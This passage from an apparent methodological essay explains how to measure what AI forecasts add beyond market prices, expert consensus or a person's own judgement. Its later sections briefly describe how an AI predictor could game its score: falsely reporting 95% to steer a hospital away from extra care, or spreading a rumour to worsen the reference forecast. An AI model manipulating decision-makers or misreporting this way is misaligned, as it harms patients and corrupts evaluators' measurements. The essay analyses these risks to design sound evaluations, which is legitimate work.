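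Vaticinus attributes the fall in the coefficient to collinearity. This isn't fully convincing, because mild collinearity would normally make a coefficient noisier rather than lower. Every pair answered the same questions, so a few questions may have lowered the coefficient across pairs. The conclusion that the models had almost nothing to lose rests on Δ*LL* and doesn't depend on the collinearity explanation.

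Neither the coefficient nor Δ*LL* can rank individual models on this benchmark. Vaticinus tested split-half reliability by repeatedly splitting each round's questions into random halves and comparing the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score but only 0.22 for the coefficient and 0.09 for Δ*LL*. The low correlations are partly due to measurement noise, and may also arise because the models' contributions are all so close to zero that there is no real ranking to recover. Vaticinus therefore uses Δ*LL* only as an average over groups of forecasters.

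### When the reference needs correcting

The log-odds regression corrects a reference that is uniformly overconfident or underconfident, but not one with a more complicated bias. Suppose a market's prices are accurate up to 80%, but events priced at 95% happen only 80% of the time. A straight line can't correct the high prices without distorting the others. An advisor that repeats the price but caps it at 80% will therefore get a positive Δ*LL*, even though its advice is a function of the reference and its contribution, as defined at the outset, is zero.

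The remedy is to recalibrate the reference with a more flexible curve before adding the advice, but this takes a lot of data. Vaticinus tried it on a single round of questions. The recalibration made the reference so noisy that the language models' apparent contribution jumped to 0.05 nats, which Vaticinus rejects as an artefact. An evaluator would do better to estimate the curve from several years of earlier prices on the same exchange.

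The straight line can also miss a contribution. If an advisor adds information only when the price is near 50%, a single coefficient averages those questions with others where the advisor's disagreements with the price are noise. *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) showed that whether one forecast encompasses another can depend on how the evaluator combines them. A zero coefficient therefore rules out only the kind of contribution that the chosen model can represent. An evaluator who expects the advice to help on questions priced near 50% can add a separate coefficient for them, preferably before seeing the outcomes.

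### Bias and sample size

Adding advice to the model never worsens its fit to the same data, and even pure noise usually improves it slightly. If the advice adds nothing, the average gain is about 1/(2*N*) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. This bias inflates the gain most for forecasters who answered the fewest questions, so an evaluator should subtract 1/(2*N*) before comparing groups. After the subtraction, the gain from worthless advice averages zero but is negative about two thirds of the time, because occasional large gains balance frequent small losses.

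In Vaticinus, subtracting the bias reduced the average contribution of standard language models from 0.0046 nats to 0.0012. The bias was largest for the newest models because the number of resolved market questions per round fell from about 250 in 2024 and 2025 to between 40 and 100 in 2026.

The same theory gives the number of questions a test needs. When the advice adds nothing, 2*N* × Δ*LL* exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for significance. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true contribution multiplied by 2*N* has to be about 7.85. Hence

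$$N \approx \frac{3.9}{\text{true contribution in nats}}.$$

| True contribution | As useful as learning that a 50% question is really at | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 72% | About 40 |
| 0.01 nats | 57% | About 400 |
| 0.001 nats | 52% | About 4,000 |

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. The 1,610 questions on which Alur and colleagues tested their forecaster come from 322 markets, each at five dates. All five forecasts for a market share one outcome, so they provide less information than forecasts for five separate markets would. If the correlation within markets were 0.5, the 1,610 questions would provide about as much information as 540 independent ones. Markets on the same election or interest-rate decision are also related. The margin of error is therefore usually calculated by resampling whole markets, or whole groups of related markets, instead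 of single questions.

### What the tests have found

Alur and colleagues beat the price on liquid markets with a weighted average of the price and their system's forecast, choosing the weights to minimise the Brier score. The system got a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), and the price got the rest. The combination scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the system. To calculate the combination's score, they predicted each question using a weight estimated from the other questions.

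The table of results has a small inconsistency. The two weights sum to one, so the interval for the price's weight should run from 0.53 to 0.88, but the table gives 0.53 to 0.80. The lower end for the system's weight may therefore be 0.20 instead of 0.12, and both values are above zero.

The more serious limitation is that they required the weights to sum to one and included no intercept. This kind of restriction rewarded the advisor who always said 50%. Their system deliberately moves its forecasts away from 50%, so the restriction is unlikely to have rewarded it for the same reason. Still, the test can't separate new information from a correction to the price, and recalibration alone can produce a gain of this size. In Vaticinus's attempt on a different set of markets, recalibration improved the price's Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047.

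On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the weight on Alur and colleagues' system was 0.87. Combining the system with the market price scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's own 0.075, and they conclude that the price added nothing. But the interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, so the data are also consistent with a useful price. Fitted combinations often perform poorly in small samples. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that simple averages have often beaten them in practice, and that the usual explanation is error in estimating the weights.

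Vaticinus used the unrestricted log-odds regression on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. The standard models contributed about 0.001 nats beyond the market price, and the result barely changed with different limits on extreme probabilities. An out-of-sample check on the July 2024 round gave −0.001. The data include 370,972 forecasts but at most several thousand independent tests, because many models answered the same questions.

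Newer models did no better. Those released by the middle of 2024 averaged 0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. Vaticinus describes the trend as "non-positive", which is fair, but the decline probably means little because a true contribution can't be negative under ideal use. The negative average must come from chance or from imperfect bias correction in the smaller recent rounds.

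To show that the measure could detect a contribution, Vaticinus applied it to 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round. They averaged 0.091 nats after the correction, about 75 times the models' figure. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.084 and the models −0.003. Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.177 for this difference. The difference is therefore only just significant, and the ratio of 75 is very uncertain.

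The human figure may also be too high. In Vaticinus's data, the superforecasters' median beat the market price by 0.044 on the Brier scale. On market questions from the same round, the lead was 0.0225 in Alur and colleagues' figures and 0.0173 in Dominus's, which used the price on the day forecasts were due. The sets of resolved questions differ somewhat, and an older reference price would make the superforecasters' lead look larger.

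The newest evidence comes from *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), which recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions while they were still open in September 2026, then gave the saved results to language models once the outcomes were known. The models didn't see the market price. On the 144 questions that had settled, the average forecast of four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) had a final Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.176 for the market. Blending this average with the market price didn't beat the market either, scoring 0.189 when the models got half the weight and 0.179 when they got a fifth.

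### Putting the blends on the same scale

Tao and colleagues chose their weights in advance instead of fitting them, so this isn't an encompassing test. But their published scores are enough to work out roughly what the best weight would have been. For a weighted average that gives the advice a weight *w*,

$$B_{\text{blend}} = (1-w)B_r + wB_v - w(1-w)d^2,$$

where $B_r$ and $B_v$ are the Brier scores of the reference and the advice, and $d^2$ is the average squared distance between them. A small weight on the advice helps exactly when $B_v - B_r$ is less than $d^2$. In other words, the advice may be worse than the reference, as long as it is worse by less than its squared distance from it. C passes, because its Brier score is 0.05 worse and its average squared distance from the consensus is 0.13. D fails because both figures are 0.16.

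Solving the equation for $d^2$ gives the following approximate results.

| Forecasts | Brier score minus the market's | Squared distance from the price | Best weight on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.33 |
| Tao and colleagues, all dates | 0.025 | 0.026 | About 0 |
| Tao and colleagues, final forecasts | 0.043 | 0.034 | Below 0 |

No positive weight on Tao and colleagues' models would therefore have been useful on this batch, even with a finer choice of weights. Trading simulations support this conclusion. If the models' forecasts had contained information that traders hadn't yet acted on, prices should have moved towards them. Instead, prices tended to move away, and a rule that bought whichever side a model favoured and sold at the next collection date, usually two days later, lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, including trading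 costs.

This doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues as sharply as the table suggests, because a contribution as small as the one they found could easily have gone unnoticed. If both the price and the combination are calibrated, their improvement of about 0.005 on the Brier scale corresponds to at least 0.01 nats. Detecting 0.01 nats takes about 400 independent questions. With 144 questions, only contributions above about 0.027 nats can be detected reliably.

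### Search, liquidity, model or method

Differences in liquidity don't explain the results well. An advisor should have more to add in thinly traded markets, yet the standard models added almost nothing on ForecastBench, which includes play-money markets and forecasting platforms. Alur and colleagues' system got its positive weight on markets they had selected for heavy trading.

The age of the models doesn't explain them either. Tao and colleagues used models from the summer of 2026, well after Alur and colleagues published their results, and Vaticinus found no improvement with release date. Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September 2026. It scored 0.208 alone, within the margin of error of the three best older models and behind the market. They didn't blend it with the price, so we don't know what it would add.

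Search is a more plausible explanation. Alur and colleagues' system runs ten searches independently, has another AI agent investigate where the resulting forecasts disagree, and then adjusts the final probability. Most of the forecasts in Vaticinus's main sample came from models without such tools. Outside teams' systems, many of which had search, averaged 0.0040 nats, compared with 0.0012 for the standard models. This lead disappeared when Vaticinus removed the outside systems' best round.

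Tao and colleagues' results show that giving a model search results isn't enough if they leave out relevant information. When their models did much worse than the market, an AI judge that knew the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't received as to information they had misread. Switching Gemini 3.8 Flash from one search service to another changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models. Their models could only read what a fixed set of queries had returned, whereas Alur and colleagues' system could follow up on what it found.

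Leaked outcomes could produce the same pattern. The liquid markets in Alur and colleagues' test had already resolved when they ran it, and a leaked answer counts fully as added information in an encompassing test because the price didn't contain it. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches on 60 settled questions using date filters, Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.224 to 0.137 with one service and 0.080 with another. Alur and colleagues screened their search results much more carefully, and removing every suspicious result changed their overall ForecastBench score by only 0.0002. They don't report the same check for the combination with market prices.

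They also tested their system on markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within days, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 and the market had one of 0.111, but the sample was too small to distinguish the two. They did not report results for a combination of the system's and the market's forecasts.

Both groups have an interest in the answer. Alur and colleagues were testing their own system, and Vaticinus, which also builds forecasting systems, reached a conclusion that favours specialised research tools over ordinary models. A live test with the unrestricted regression could settle much of the disagreement. The test would need about 400 independent questions to detect a contribution of 0.01 nats. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues were finding about 1,500 suitable open questions every night, though many were probably related.

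## Estimating what the consensus would have been without the advisor

Skill scores and encompassing tests both assume that the advisor did not influence the reference. Once traders or experts start reading the advisor's output, their own views partly repeat its advice, so comparing the advice with those views understates what it added. The evaluator then has to estimate what the consensus would have been without the advice. We can call this estimate the "counterfactual consensus", though the term isn't standard. Most methods for producing one come from research on other topics.

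Suppose a market gives an event a 50% chance. An advisor then publishes a forecast of 80%, and traders who follow it move the price to 78%. If 80% is correct, replacing the old price with the advice improves the expected Brier score by 0.3 squared, or 0.09, while replacing the new price improves it by only 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. An evaluator who used the later price as the baseline would credit the advisor with less than half a percent of the improvement it made.

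The estimate is also needed when nobody recorded the consensus. For example, a laboratory may want to know whether an AI's prediction about an experiment was surprising, but have no record of what specialists expected before the result came out.

### Freezing the consensus or withholding the advice

The simplest baseline is the consensus just before the advisor publishes, if someone saved it at the time. In the example, using the 50% price gives the advisor full credit. This baseline becomes less suitable as time passes, because the market might have moved anyway. Suppose other news would have moved the price to 65% by the next day. For someone who acts then, the advice improves the expected Brier score by only 0.15 squared, or about 0.02. The baseline also includes any earlier influence the advisor had. If many traders consult the same chatbot every morning, the price reflects some of its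 opinions before it publishes anything new.

Withholding advice at random deals with the first problem, and with the second if the evaluator controls who can use the advisor. The advisor forecasts every question, and the evaluator publishes a random half of the forecasts and keeps the rest sealed for, say, a week. The sealed forecasts can't have influenced the consensus at the end of the week, so the evaluator can test whether they still add information to it. Comparing the two halves shows whether publishing the advice made the consensus more accurate.

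This design has only been proposed for AI advisors, but Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did something similar with bets. They point out that historical attempts to manipulate markets are hard to judge because nobody knows how prices would otherwise have moved. So in each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

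The bets were random, so they contained no information about the events. A lasting price change after an advisor publishes is therefore evidence that the advisor has influence, but not that it had any information about the events. Prices recovered by 47% in a week on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% on other questions. This may be because traders on those questions had another estimate to consult, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

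Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that their experiment needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in average prices after a week. Detecting an effect on accuracy would probably take more markets, because outcomes are noisier than prices. Closely related questions also have to go into the same half, since advice on who will win an election affects the market on who will lose it.

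An evaluator can instead withhold the advice from some forecasters. Their average forecast on each question then estimates what the consensus would have been without the advisor, as long as the two groups don't talk to each other. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) made a similar comparison, using separate markets for humans, AI traders and both together to predict whether published findings would replicate. The human-only market was the most accurate in some fields, and the mixed market was the most accurate in another. In one field the AI market got three predictions right and the mixed market got two, so some of these differences may be luck.

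### Removing the advisor from an ensemble

When a consensus forecast is an average of a known list of forecasts, the evaluator can delete the advisor's forecast and recalculate. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, did this for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from over 90 research groups. Their leave-one-out measure is the combined forecast's score with a model included minus its score without that model, where higher scores are better.

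Leave-one-out gives too little credit to forecasters who duplicate each other. Suppose an ensemble averages the 70% consensus from the four-advisor example with Advisor B's forecasts of 90% and 50%. Its forecasts are 80% and 60%, and its Brier score is 0.180, compared with 0.210 without B. If a second advisor identical to B joins, the score improves to 0.174. Removing either one worsens the score by only 0.006, so leave-one-out credits the pair with about 0.011 in total, although together they improved the score by 0.036.

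The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by averaging over every order in which the forecasters could have joined. For forecaster *i* out of *n*, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *S* is a set of other forecasters and *v* is the ensemble's score with that set. In the example, the consensus is always in the ensemble. The first copy of B to join adds 0.030 and the second adds 0.006, so each gets the average of about 0.018, and the two shares add up to 0.036. Kim and colleagues had no permanent member, and an ensemble of nobody has no score, so they left out the empty set and adjusted the weights. The calculation also becomes slow with many models, because each new model doubles the number of sets.

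They applied both measures to ten models' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states over 109 weeks. The table shows five of the models. The error is the weighted interval score, which measures how well a forecast's ranges fit the outcome. A lower error is better, but for the other two columns, higher is better.

| Model | Error | Leave-one-out | Shapley version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
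| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 45.8 | −0.21 | 1.06 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.00 | −1.94 |

More accurate models were usually more important, but there were exceptions. Karlen-pypm was more important than BPagano-RtDriven even though it was slightly less accurate and got the worst available score whenever it missed a forecast. Five of the ten models had negative leave-one-out values, meaning the ensemble did better when any one of them was removed. Three of those five had positive Shapley values because they helped smaller ensembles.

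The exceptions can be extreme in a single week. For Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, the least accurate of nine models was the most important. It was the only one that predicted too many deaths, so it pulled the average up towards the truth.

Importance in this sense depends on a fixed rule for combining the forecasts, so it isn't the same as contribution. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, the quantity being forecast averages 0, two forecasters always predict −1 and −0.5, and the third forecaster's prediction varies from run to run. When the third prediction is 1.5, it is the furthest from the truth but also the most important, because the three predictions then average 0. It offsets the bias in the other two but provides no information, since anyone with the first two forecasters' track record could get the same result by adding 0.75 to their average.

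Deleting an advisor's forecast doesn't remove its influence on forecasters who read the advice before submitting their own. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) formally states the condition necessary for deletion to work: if experts don't communicate, each would have given the same answer whoever else took part.

### Simulating the experts

When nobody recorded a consensus, a separate model could predict what experts would have said. Using such predictions to score an advisor is still a proposal, but several groups have tested whether language models can reproduce the results of real surveys.

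Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, had a language model fill in a quarterly survey of American economic forecasters. They gave it details about each real participant, the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The simulated panel resembled the real one in its median forecasts, its accuracy and the way it revised its views. Its accuracy fell slightly when they removed the personal details and much more when they removed the previous medians.

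The simulation therefore relied heavily on a recorded consensus, which an evaluator in this situation lacks. If the advisor had already influenced last quarter's forecasters, the simulated consensus would reflect that influence too.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) found a similar dependence on past answers. They asked GPT-5.4 to predict 6,075 survey answers in which finance chiefs had rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The predictions explained 10% of the variation in answers when the prompt included none of the person's earlier answers, and 49% when it included more than three. Averages were easier to predict, which is encouraging because a consensus is usually an average. Consumer sentiment and professional growth forecasts together explained 32% of the quarterly variation in the chiefs' average optimism, and adding the model's average prediction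 raised this to 72%.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about surveys in general: polling many models can't replace polling real people, and simulations are most reliable when they use data from the same survey.

Simulated experts also agree with one another too much. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o play 2,368 economics-related characters in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's forecasting survey. The simulated panel was about as accurate as the real one, but for the following year's inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points among the characters and 0.24 among the real experts. If an advisor's forecast were 0.3 points above the median, it would be an unremarkable 1.2 standard deviations away in the real panel but about seven in the simulated one. An evaluator who used the simulation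 would greatly overestimate how unusual the advice was.

### When the simulated experts know the answer

Outcomes in a model's training data can make an advisor look better than it is. When a model simulates experts at some past date to provide the baseline, knowing the outcomes makes that baseline too accurate, so the advisor seems to contribute less than it did.

The usual precaution is to tell the model to answer as of the earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on nine models and 477 questions. The models forecast better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. Because the later questions might have been harder, Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2,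 whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models were about equally accurate on questions too recent for either one's training data.

Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date may mainly change what it says it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked GPT-5 to predict past economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. With this instruction, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. Asking the model what it knows is no more reliable. GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the questions it had said it didn't know the answer to, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

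These results cast doubt on some of the checks in the survey simulations. Graham and colleagues note that their model showed no extra pessimism in early 2020 when they set its cutoff just before the pandemic, but this check covers only one quarter. Hansen and colleagues asked their model to recall past economic figures and found errors 16 times larger than in its forecasts for the current quarter, but the forecasting prompts included recent data, which made that task easier.

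Surveys from after the training cutoff provide a cleaner test. Iadisernia and Camassa used six rounds from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o remained competitive with the experts. Another option is a model trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as *DatedGPT* (2026). *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes its own such models as giving a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. Models of this kind are still small, and Qian and colleagues found that they did little better than chance on facts from before or after their cutoffs, so they would probably be poor substitutes for experts.

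### What researchers would have expected

A simulated consensus is obviously useful in research, because specialists rarely write down what they expect from an experiment. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did record their expectations, by surveying 249 experts on whether talking to a sycophantic chatbot would make people's decisions more or less alike. The conversations made decisions more alike, but 82.3% of the experts had expected something else. An AI that had predicted the result would have added something to this consensus.

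Some evidence suggests that models can make such predictions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that beat human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work. The system also worked on unpublished ideas, whose results can't have been in its training data. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested models on results from 2024 onwards. These results postdate the training data of one model, Llama 3.1, but the main model, Qwen3, has no published training cutoff.

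An evaluator should choose a simulator by how well it matches recorded expert opinions, regardless of how well it predicts outcomes. A system that predicts results better than experts may be a good advisor, but its predictions are a bad estimate of what the experts would have said. To simulate the sycophancy survey, for example, a model would have had to reproduce the experts' mistake.

An evaluator could run this check without a full survey by paying experts to answer a random sample of the questions and testing the simulator on those. Similarly, in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, people predicted what a researcher would conclude about a list of claims, and earned more the closer their predictions were to the conclusions she then reached.

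Asking a chatbot what a field already believes can mislead an evaluator. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. An evaluator who relied on those answers could mistake a new prediction for common knowledge.

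### Crediting views that the consensus later adopts

A fifth idea is to wait and see whether the consensus moves towards the advisor. This too is only a proposal, but it has some mathematical support. If *r* is the reference, *v* the advice and *Y* the outcome, the advice reduces the squared error by

$$(r-Y)^2 - (v-Y)^2 = (r-v)(r+v-2Y).$$

Because *Y* isn't squared on the right-hand side, replacing it with its probability doesn't change the expected value. A later consensus can therefore replace the outcome if it is the correct probability given everything known by then, including the advice. This removes the effect of luck in the outcome and gives an answer sooner. In the opening example, where the price went from 50% to 78%, the advisor would get a credit of 0.078, close to the true 0.09.

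A later consensus may have moved only because of the advisor's influence. Suppose one of Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets pushes a price from 50% to 55%, and we treat the 55% as advice. A week later the price is still about 3.7 points higher than it would have been without the bet, so the bettor gets a credit of 0.0012 under the formula. But moving a well-calibrated price by 5 points for no reason makes its expected Brier score 0.0025 worse.

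A crowd can also adopt an AI's mistakes. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulated 60 people reaching a consensus after seeing an AI's prediction. When everyone saw the same prediction from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the crowd was also right 85% of the time and corrected only 19% of the AI's errors. Giving each person a separate AI prediction raised both figures to 99%. With the shared prediction, an evaluator who gave the AI credit whenever the crowd later agreed with it would have given it credit for most of its errors. Opinion can also move towards an advisor's view because of fashion. If a research method becomes popular with funders, an advisor that always recommended it will look prescient even if the method doesn't work.

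Even without influence or fashion, the evaluator needs a record of every dissent. An advisor that knows nothing could disagree with the consensus on 100 questions, choosing the direction by coin flip. If the consensus later moves noticeably on 40 of them, it will move towards the advisor on about 20. Those 20 would look impressive on their own, and the evaluator would need the other 80 to see that the advisor was guessing. The record must also include the size of each disagreement, because the formula penalises overshooting. Sealing the advice until the evaluator has saved the later consensus would remove the advisor's influence, but not the effects of fashion.

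### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Advice can change the event itself as well as opinions about it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. No single forecast for them can be accurate, because any forecast up to 70% leads to 90% mortality and any higher forecast leads to 20%. The best expected Brier score is 0.13, for a forecast of exactly 70%, which denies the patients extra care. A forecast just above 70% would save most of them but have a worse expected score of 0.41.

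To judge the advisor in such cases, the evaluator needs to know both the counterfactual consensus and how many patients would have died without the forecasts. Randomly withholding forecasts could show the latter.

The hospital could ask for a separate forecast for each treatment, but this would give the predictor another incentive to mislead. An honest predictor gives 90% for ordinary care and 20% for extra care. The hospital chooses extra care, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports 95% for extra care, the hospital chooses ordinary care and the predictor's expected score improves to 0.09. Proper scoring rules give better expected scores for more predictable events, so a predictor can gain by getting the hospital to choose the treatment with the more predictable outcome.

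Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring them relative to one another, as Metaculus's Peer score does. Steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome then helps every predictor equally, so it raises no one's relative score. If the hospital also acts on the most favourable forecast it receives, a rival can expose the false 95% by honestly reporting 20%. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then takes the best action, assuming all the predictors know the true probabilities. So far the experiments have used only a toy environment.

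The proof treats the rivals' forecasts as fixed. If an advisor can influence them, it can profit by making them worse, as it can under any payment for beating a reference. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the consensus is 50%. An advisor that honestly says 80% improves the expected Brier score by 0.09. If it first spreads a pessimistic rumour that pushes the consensus down to 30% and then submits 80%, its measured improvement rises to 0.25. Kim and colleagues' leave-one-out measure has a similar weakness, because it rates a model as more important when the others are less accurate or make the same mistakes. Freezing the reference before the advisor says anything about the question prevents this trick, but it doesn't help if the advisor has already misled the other forecasters on the subject for months.

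## Measuring what advice adds to a person's own judgement

An evaluator can ask a person for their opinion before showing them the advice, then use that first opinion as a baseline for measuring how much the advice improves their decision. A market has no such baseline, because nobody can observe what it would have done without an advisor.

### Asking before and after

In the basic experiment, a person studies a case and records a probability or a decision, then reads the advice and answers again. A second group, chosen at random, answers twice without advice. This group is necessary because people may improve just by looking at a case again. If the advised group's Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.18 and the unadvised group's falls from 0.21 to 0.20, the advice accounts for 0.02 of the advised group's 0.03 improvement.

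Participants also need a reason to take both answers seriously. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. After each answer, participants saw an AI recommendation of "over" or "under" and could revise their estimate. One randomly chosen answer determined their bonus, and it was equally likely to be a first or second answer.

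Recording a first answer may make people reluctant to change it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used three designs to deal with this in an experiment with 227 radiologists. In one design, each radiologist read a patient's chest X-ray only once, with or without an AI's predictions. In another, they read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, they read each X-ray without the AI and later with it. The order of the readings had no detectable effect on the quality of the diagnoses.

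An evaluator can use such an experiment to calculate how far people moved towards the advice, how much their accuracy improved, and how much it could have improved if they had made the best use of the advice. The radiologists' probabilities moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. It could have improved, because the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The AI scored 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking of patients scores 1. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own reports scored 0.88.

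"Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. An AI that noticed something all five had missed would have scored lower as a result. The main results held up when Agarwal and colleagues defined the standard in other ways, but those definitions also relied on radiologists' opinions.

### Weight of advice

Researchers often summarise movement with the weight of advice:

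$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}.$$

Someone who starts at 50%, receives advice of 70% and ends at 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives a weight of 1.

The weight measures how far advice moves a person's answer, and even uninformative advice can move it. Suppose someone starts at the consensus of 70% on the 100 questions in the four-advisor example and always moves halfway towards the advice. The weight is 0.5 for B, C and D. But moving halfway averages the advice with the consensus, which improves the Brier score with B and C and worsens it with D. With A the weight is undefined, because the advice equals the first answer and the formula divides by zero. If the advice is one percentage point away from the first answer, a small change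 of mind can produce a very large weight, so evaluators should be careful about averaging weights across questions.

Lack of movement is equally hard to interpret. Kovach and colleagues found that people barely moved when the recommendation confirmed a belief they already held confidently, and much more when it contradicted one. On average, people stopped moving after an "over 21" recommendation once their first answer was above about 62%. If a source with independent evidence is right 80% of the time, its agreement should raise a 70% estimate to 90%, so these participants may have failed to use good information. But they and the AI were looking at the same photograph, so they may have been right not to move, and we can't tell which from the change in their answers alone.

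### What an ideal decider could gain

Guo and colleagues measure potential improvement with agent-complementary information value (ACIV), the difference in payoffs in their umbrella example. It is how much better an ideal decider could do by seeing both the advice and the person's decision than by seeing the decision alone. An evaluator can't see everything a person knows, but any knowledge the person uses should affect their decisions. The measure works less well when decisions are coarse. If a doctor recommends treatment at probabilities of both 55% and 95%, an AI that merely distinguishes the two would get credit for something the doctor already knew. Asking for probabilities reduces this problem.

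To estimate ACIV, an evaluator fits one model with the person's decisions alone and another with the advice added, as in an encompassing test. The evaluator then uses each model to choose the action with the highest expected payoff in each case, and compares the average payoffs. Guo and colleagues recommend cross-validation and a check that the predictions are calibrated.

They then tested whether ACIV could identify the more helpful of two equally accurate AIs. They recruited 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy to that of the second AI. The second used only the four features people could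 interpret, so its predictions gave them less new information.

| | AI with six features | AI with four features |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the AI alone | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| ACIV, in percentage points of error | 4.61 | 2.00 |
| Fall in people's error, in percentage points | 6.24 | 5.96 |

The first AI had more than twice the potential of the second, but people gained only slightly more from it. This small advantage seems to depend on how the advice was presented. Some participants received an explanation that highlighted the features through which the AI added most to human estimates, and their error fell by 6.94 points with the first AI and 5.31 with the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply that the second AI did slightly better under the other conditions, reducing error by about 6.3 points compared with 5.9 for the first. ACIV correctly measured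 what each AI could add, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that people will find it without help.

People's error could fall by more than ACIV, the supposed maximum, because the two figures have different baselines. ACIV is measured from people's guesses after recalibration, whereas the fall in error is measured from their raw guesses. Practice or a second look may also account for part of the gain, since there was no group without advice.

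Guo and colleagues also analysed existing data on 1,088 people who judged four kinds of yes/no question before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The gains below are reductions in squared error.

| Task | Potential gain (ACIV) | Realised gain | Realised as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

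They conclude that potential predicts improvement across the tasks. This is true of the top two tasks, but the census task had more potential than the cities task and produced less than half the gain. The shares are only approximate, because the two kinds of gain are again measured from different baselines.

In another dataset, people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and unaided people's answers about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their answers contained only about 30%. The AI's predictions alone were therefore a better guide to which videos were fake than the answers of people who had seen them.

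### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. Suppose a person thinks an event has a 50% chance, reads a report, and correctly revises that to 70%. An AI reads the same report and gives the same estimate. The AI has added nothing, so the person should stay at 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21.

If the person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, they multiply the odds of 7:3 by 7:3 again. The result is 49:9, or about 84%. The event still has a 70% chance, so their expected score is now

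$$0.7 \times 0.16^2 + 0.3 \times 0.84^2 \approx 0.23.$$

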